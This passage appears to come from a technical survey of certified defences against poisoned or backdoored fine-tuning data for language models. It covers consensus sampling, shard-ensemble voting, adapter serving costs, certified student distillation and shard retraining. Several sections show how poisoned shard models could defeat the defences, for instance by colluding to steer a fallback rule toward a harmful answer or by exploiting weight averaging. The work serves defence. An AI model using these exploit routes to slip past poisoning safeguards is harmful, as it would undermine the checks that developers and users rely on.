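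Copyright researchers have mostly turned to combining models one token at a time. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, found that applying the rule of Vyas and colleagues separately to each token doesn't prevent copying, because one model can dominate the whole text. Their method tracks the probability each model assigns to the text so far and gives less weight to the model that assigns the higher probability. They fine-tuned two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on separate sets of 3,000 examples, making 50 passes so that the models memorised them. The method reduced copying more than 25-fold while preserving the quality of text and code. It always answers, but it has no proven limit on harmful answers from a poisoned model.

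*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) replaces the shards with a single trusted model trained only on openly licensed text. It limits how far each token's probabilities can move from the trusted model's, and these limits add up to a budget for the whole answer. Across six pairs of models, the method removed up to 75% of the gap in copying between an ordinary model and the trusted one. A developer worried about poisoning could use the model from before fine-tuning as the trusted one, but any useful behaviour added by fine-tuning would then use up the same budget as any poison.

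### What the experiments tested

Kalai and colleagues ran two small experiments, neither of which involved poisoned fine-tuning or text answers. In one, two safe sources generated almost random 64-bit strings, and an unsafe source hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits in its strings. The algorithm suppressed longer secrets much more strongly than one-bit secrets, because even a safe source produces a one-bit secret half the time by chance.

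In the other, an image model called Janus-Pro-7B drew pictures for 30 prompts. Two sources used it normally, and a third hid a made-up credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with g = 2 returned none in 30 attempts at any R from 1 to 4. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%.

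The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. This makes Z exactly one half, and the theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The results fit these predictions, given the small sample. The experiment confirms that the algorithm can reject an answer that only one source would write, but it doesn't test whether separately trained models overlap enough to be useful.

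### Weaknesses of the risk bound

The theorem only compares the ensemble with its clean members. If clean shard models comply with a harmful request 20% of the time, five rounds give a risk bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. Clean models could comply that often because of safety drift, or because the prompt contains a jailbreak that works on all of them. Kalai and colleagues accept that their method is likely to be more useful against backdoors than against jailbreaks, since some jailbreaks work on many models.

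The developer also can't directly measure the clean models' risk on prompts that contain an unknown trigger, so an average risk of 0.1% on ordinary harmful requests is at best an estimate of the risk on triggered ones. To be 95% confident that even the average risk on ordinary requests is below about 0.1%, the developer would need to sample about 3,000 answers and find no harmful ones, assuming that the judge missed no harmful answers.

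Risk also accumulates over repeated calls. At 0.5% per prompt, 10,000 prompts could produce 50 harmful answers on average. Each time a user asks again after an abstention, they get another R rounds, so one retry raises the risk bound from 0.5% to 1%. Hidden information also adds up across prompts. For the copyright guarantee, Cohen proves that a model can meet any chosen limit on leakage per prompt and still let a user reconstruct all its training data from enough prompts. A developer who relies on consensus sampling should therefore also limit retries and cap the total risk for a whole conversation or agent task.

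### Replacing abstention with a fallback

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) introduced Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. It runs the same R rounds. If they all fail, it keeps up to g of the rejected answers, choosing those that had the highest chance of acceptance, and returns the one whose S − g highest probabilities have the largest sum.

The method assumes that fewer than half of the models are unsafe. Its risk bound is the original bound plus (1 − Z)^R times the chance that the fallback returns something harmful. The paper treats the added term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. That argument fails when overlap is low, because the term then shrinks slowly and the paper's final bound also limits R to the number of models. With 20 models and Z = 3.1%, the method still uses the fallback more than 53% of the time after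 20 rounds.

An attacker can also exploit how the fallback chooses an answer. With S = 20 and g = 16, it adds up the four highest probabilities, and four poisoned models can supply all of them by assigning probability 1 to the same harmful answer. If R = 5, every rejected answer remains a candidate, so the fallback chooses the harmful one whenever a poisoned model has generated it in any round. When the clean models overlap too little for the ensemble to accept any answer, this happens 67% of the time, whereas ordinary consensus sampling would abstain.

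In the paper's experiments, Reliable Consensus Sampling raised the "safe rate" from 20% to 83% when fewer than half of the models were unsafe, and from 1% to 68% when the unsafe models colluded. The safe rate is the share of runs that ended with an answer from a safe model, so every abstention counts against the original algorithm. The remaining runs give a different picture:

| Setting | Method | Answer from a safe model | Abstained | Answer from an unsafe model |
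|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Fewer than half unsafe | Reliable version | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The reliable version returned about twice as many answers from unsafe models. Not all of these would be harmful, and the experiments simulated the unsafe models by altering the safe models' probabilities, so the figures are weak evidence about real poisoning. Still, the increase is a drawback for a developer who considers a harmful answer much worse than no answer.

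For a developer who needs an answer every time, the starting model is a safer fallback, provided it is clean. Poisoned shard models can then force the ensemble to use the starting model's answer, but they can't change that answer. The fallback adds at most the starting model's own risk on that prompt, but the answer loses whatever fine-tuning would have contributed.

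## Running the ensemble, or replacing it with one model

Splitting the data adds little to the total work of training. Ghitu and Wicker trained and deployed their 500 tool-calling models in under two hours on a single graphics card. After training, however, every answer requires running S models instead of one.

### The time each answer takes

On one NVIDIA L40 card, the starting model took 0.3 seconds to choose a tool, and the 500 shard models took 150 seconds when run one after another. At 10,000 tool calls a day, one model would need 50 minutes of computing, while the ensemble would need about 17 cards running all day. Ghitu and Wicker note that running the models in parallel brings the wait back to 0.3 seconds, but this requires more hardware and the total computing stays the same.

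Training only the last three of the model's 16 layers cut the time about sixfold, to roughly 25 seconds, presumably because the first 13 layers are the same in every shard model, so the computer can run them once per prompt. Training fewer layers also lowered accuracy.

Smaller models also reduce the computing time. When Wang and Feizi narrowed their image networks, a vote of sixteen took 77.9 seconds to label 50,000 images, against 13.6 seconds for one wide network. The vote took about six times as long as the single network, rather than the sixteen times expected if all the networks were wide. To get a similar saving, a developer who fine-tunes a language model would have to start from a smaller model, which would probably lower the quality of every answer.

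Stopping early saves work without changing any result. Suppose 500 models vote between two options, ties go to the winner, and the developer wants a radius of 50. Once 300 models have chosen the same option, the other 200 don't need to run, because even if they all disagreed, the lead would be 100 and the radius 50.

Voting on phrases instead of tokens reduces waiting. With five-token phrases, the models pause to vote 20 times in a 100-token answer instead of 100 times, although each model still writes as many tokens. Ghitu and Wicker report that phrase voting did not reduce computation for stability certificates but cut it fivefold for validity certificates, where they prompted every model again at each step of the harmful target. Checking a target takes less computation if each model reads the prompt and the whole target together, because it then predicts the next token at every position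 in a single pass. For a 60-token target and 20 models, this takes 20 passes, compared with 1,200 promptings token by token or 240 phrase by phrase.

### Many adapters on one starting model

If the shard models are low-rank adapters, the server needs only one copy of the starting model, plus S small adapter files. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined 7,051 public adapters and found a median file size of 160 MiB for starting models with 8 billion parameters. An adapter takes up about half its file size in a graphics card's memory, so 500 of them would need about 42 GB. The starting model adds 16 GB, for a total of about 58 GB, compared with about 8,000 GB for 500 full copies. Larger models need larger adapters. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) gives an example with 2 GB per adapter, or 1 TB for 500.

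The adapters can also run in parallel. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how servers batch requests for different adapters, do the starting model's calculations for the whole batch together, and add each adapter's correction separately. The server then doesn't have to reread the large weight matrices from memory for every shard model. Ghitu and Wicker's 150 seconds don't include this saving, so a well-built system should be faster.

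Software for serving many adapters already exists. Of the 62 research systems that Kliukovkin reviewed, ten had run with 1,000 or more adapters, though the median main experiment used 20. Most of these systems are designed for many customers who each request one adapter, so they can keep popular adapters in GPU memory and load the rest when needed. A shard ensemble uses every adapter on every prompt, so the server must either hold them all in GPU memory or keep reloading them.

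Long prompts may need more memory than the adapters. As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. Ordinary adapters change these results, so each shard model needs its own cache. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes about 131 KB per token. A 2,000-token prompt therefore needs 0.26 GB for one model and 131 GB for 500.

*Activated LoRA* (2025) avoids this duplication by switching each adapter on only after a fixed marker that follows the prompt, so all the adapters can reuse the starting model's cache. With a five-token marker, 500 models would process 4,500 tokens for that prompt instead of about a million. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, added the method to vLLM, a widely used serving program, and measured delays up to 58 times lower than with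 ordinary adapters when generating 16 tokens. They report slightly lower accuracy on complex tasks such as those with longer outputs, so the method looks best suited to the one-word verdicts of a refusal gate. Sharing the cache preserves the certificate because the cache depends only on the starting model.

Other ways of saving memory can void the certificate. Compress-then-Serve, one of the systems in Kliukovkin's review, expresses a collection of adapters in terms of one shared set of matrices. A single poisoned adapter could influence those matrices and, through them, every vote. Letting one shard model reuse a cache that another computed causes the same problem.

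### Using the ensemble for only some decisions

A developer can save most of the running cost by letting one main model, trained on all the data, do most of the work.

| Use of the ensemble | When the shard models run | What the certificate covers | What it leaves uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal gate | Once per prompt, for a short verdict | The decision to refuse or answer | The text of any answer |
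| Approval of risky actions | When the main model proposes a listed action | The verdict on the action as described | All other text and actions, and failures to act |
| Offline audit | On test prompts or saved logs | The ensemble's own answers | Everything the main model does |

When the ensemble approves actions, ordinary program code should decide which actions count as risky, because a poisoned main model could label a dangerous action as routine. The certificate assumes that poisoning doesn't change the prompt, but here the main model writes part of what the shard models read, so one poisoned example could change the input to all of them.

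A weaker guarantee remains. If approval takes 15 of 20 votes and an attacker has poisoned five shards, any approved action has votes from at least ten clean shard models. The main model's description of the action could still have misled them, so the shard models should receive the user's original request and the exact fields of the proposed call, but not the main model's argument for it.

An offline audit takes the least compute. At 150 seconds each, 1,000 test prompts would take about 42 hours on one card. The audit can show where the main model and the ensemble disagree, although they may disagree because the ensemble's models were trained on small shards, not because of poison. Agreement on the test prompts does not guarantee agreement on a prompt with an unknown trigger. Auditing logs of real use is more likely to catch a trigger because the logs include any prompts that attackers sent,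 but the main model will already have answered them.

### Why averaging the weights loses the certificate

Averaging the shard models' weights would produce a single model that costs no more to run than the starting model. But one corrupted member can move an average anywhere. Suppose a developer averages 20 sets of weights, w₁ to w₂₀, and an attacker who controls the last set wants the average to equal T. The attacker chooses

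w₂₀ = 20T − (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₉)

and the average is exactly T. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) gives this proof for any weighted average and notes that a realistic attacker would have to estimate the other members' values.

An attacker who can only plant training examples has less control, because the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far training can move the weights. But this limit doesn't guarantee that any particular answer stays the same. In an ensemble, a corrupted model changes only one vote, however extreme its weights are.

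Combining predictions also worked better than combining weights in experiments. In *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2024), weight averaging collapsed when 10% of participants sent random noise. Training on the participants' predictions lost little accuracy even when 45% of them returned random labels, though both attacks were crude. Narang and colleagues averaged four adapters, of which one, two or three had learned from bad medical advice. The averaged model gave bad advice in 5, 19 and 29 of 80 answers respectively. With their rule, which compares each model with the starting model, the counts were 3, 4 and 3.

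### A student that keeps the certificate

The developer can instead train one new model, called a student, on the ensemble's answers. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) used this arrangement to protect privacy. It trained "teacher" models on separate parts of the private data and a student on a fixed number of labels chosen by their noisy vote. Protection against poisoning needs no noise, and the certificate can carry over to the student:

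1. The developer fixes a list of prompts that the suspect data cannot have influenced.
2. The ensemble answers every prompt. Let r be the smallest certified radius among these answers.
3. An attack of size r or less changes none of the answers, so the student's training set stays exactly the same.
4. If training is deterministic and starts from the clean starting model, the student is also exactly the same.

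The result is in some ways stronger than a certificate for a vote, because it covers every word the student outputs for any prompt, including one with a trigger. It also requires only one model at run time.

A single answer with a small radius limits the student, because r is the smallest radius on the whole list. If 999 answers have a radius of 9 and one has a radius of 0, the student has a radius of 0. In Ghitu and Wicker's preference-trained ensembles, the basic vote failed to certify even the first token against one poisoned example on 5% to 14% of prompts, so long answers are unsuitable. A more realistic student would learn tool choices, or a fixed refusal wherever the ensemble votes to refuse, while the starting model writes the other answers. Even then, every vote on the list would need a large lead.

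Dropping the prompts with close votes reopens the gap. Suppose there are 20 shard models and the developer keeps only prompts with a radius of at least 5. A prompt with a vote of 15 to 5 just qualifies. One poisoned example can make the vote 14 to 6, which lowers the radius to 4 and removes the prompt from the student's training set, even though the winning answer is the same. The poisoned shard model votes on every prompt, so it could remove hundreds of borderline prompts, or add others that had just missed the threshold.

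Filtering is safe only against attacks too small to change any kept answer or any decision to keep or drop a prompt. If every vote in this example were either 20 to 0 or 11 to 9, the student would have a radius of 3, because moving an 11 to 9 vote to 15 to 5 takes four changes. On a long list, some votes will probably fall at the threshold and reduce the radius to 0. The developer can avoid this by choosing the prompts without looking at the votes, for example based only on the starting model's answers.

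The prompts also have to be trustworthy. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) describes training the student on public, unlabelled data, which is suitable for privacy but could contain prompts planted by an attacker. Reusing prompts from the fine-tuning set is worse, because every poisoned example then adds its prompt to the student's training set.

### Multi-teacher distillation without a certificate

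In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang and colleagues train one teacher model on each data source. The teachers then jointly write new answers to all the sources' prompts, using a rule that combines their probabilities at each token. A fresh copy of the starting model, the student, is trained on those answers. The table compares the teachers' joint answers with the student's. The wanted behaviour was ending answers with a joke, except in the third test, where it was identifying the purpose of a user's request.

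| Unwanted behaviour in the sources | Wanted behaviour, teachers | Wanted, student | Unwanted, teachers | Unwanted, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different opening word in each of two sources | 95.3% | 94.1% | 0% | 0% |
| A hidden animal preference in each of two sources | 88.3% | 86.2% | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Bad medical advice in three of four | 86.9% | 86.7% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Bad medical advice in five of six | 78.4% | 63.4% | 1.6% | 3.8% |

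In the third test, the student was far safer than a model trained on all the sources together, which gave bad medical advice in 42.5% of answers. In the fourth, the student did worse than its teachers on both measures, though Narang and colleagues caution that the two evaluations were not fully matched.

These results are encouraging, but they don't prove how much poisoning the student can withstand. The paper's one lemma shows that a different method, which trains a student to stay close to every teacher, only averages the teachers. If one of two teachers raises a word's probability by 40% and the other leaves it unchanged, the student still raises it by at least 18%. The main method also reuses the sources' prompts, so the proof for a certified student doesn't apply to it.

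One of the combining rules takes the smallest probability that any teacher gives each token, then scales these probabilities so they add up to 100%. It therefore shares the weakness that Cohen found in the copyright method. If a clean teacher gives a refusal 99% and a harmful opening 1%, and a poisoned teacher gives the harmful opening almost 100%, the rule also gives the harmful opening almost 100%.

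The rule that compares teachers with the starting model is safer. Before scaling, it keeps each token's probability between the starting model's and any clean teacher's. If the starting model and one clean teacher each give a harmful token at most 0.1%, and their probabilities overlap by 85%, the token's final probability is at most 0.1%/0.85, about 0.12%, even if all the other teachers are poisoned. This limit follows from the rule's definition, but it weakens quickly over many tokens and doesn't carry over to the student. Narang and colleagues didn't test sources that adapt their data to the rule.

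### Retraining only the affected shards

Splitting the data also reduces the computation needed to remove poison once someone finds it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduces SISA, a method for deleting people's data from a trained model at their request. SISA splits the data in the same way and, after a deletion, retrains only the model whose shard has changed. It wasn't designed to counter poisoning, but the same procedure removes poisoned examples. With 20 equal shards, removing one example takes a twentieth of the computation of full retraining.

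The saving shrinks as the number of poisoned examples grows. If k examples fall at random into S shards, the expected share of shards to retrain is 1 − (1 − 1/S)^k. For 50 examples, that share is 92% with 20 shards and 10% with 500. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit of sharding disappears at about three deletions per shard, where the formula gives about 95%.

Dividing each shard into slices saves further work. Training adds one slice at a time, and the model is saved before each addition, so retraining can restart from the last version that had not seen the deleted example. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, removing 8 examples from a set of shopping records was 4.6 times as fast as full retraining, and removing 18 from a set of house-number photographs was 2.5 times as fast. Adapters make the saved versions small, but slicing would save little time on shards of only 100 examples.

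The votes can help locate the poison. If three of 20 shard models comply with a harmful request that the others refuse, their shards are the obvious ones to check first. With 500 shards of 100 examples each, one person could read an outvoted model's whole shard in an afternoon. A model can also be outvoted because of an ordinary mistake, so the search may find nothing.

After the clean-up, the developer recomputes the certificates from the new votes. They cover poison the search missed, but each clean example deleted by mistake also counts towards the attack size. A radius of 7 covers, for example, four missed insertions and three mistaken deletions. A student needs retraining only if one of the answers it learned from has changed, whereas a main model trained on all the data needs retraining from scratch.
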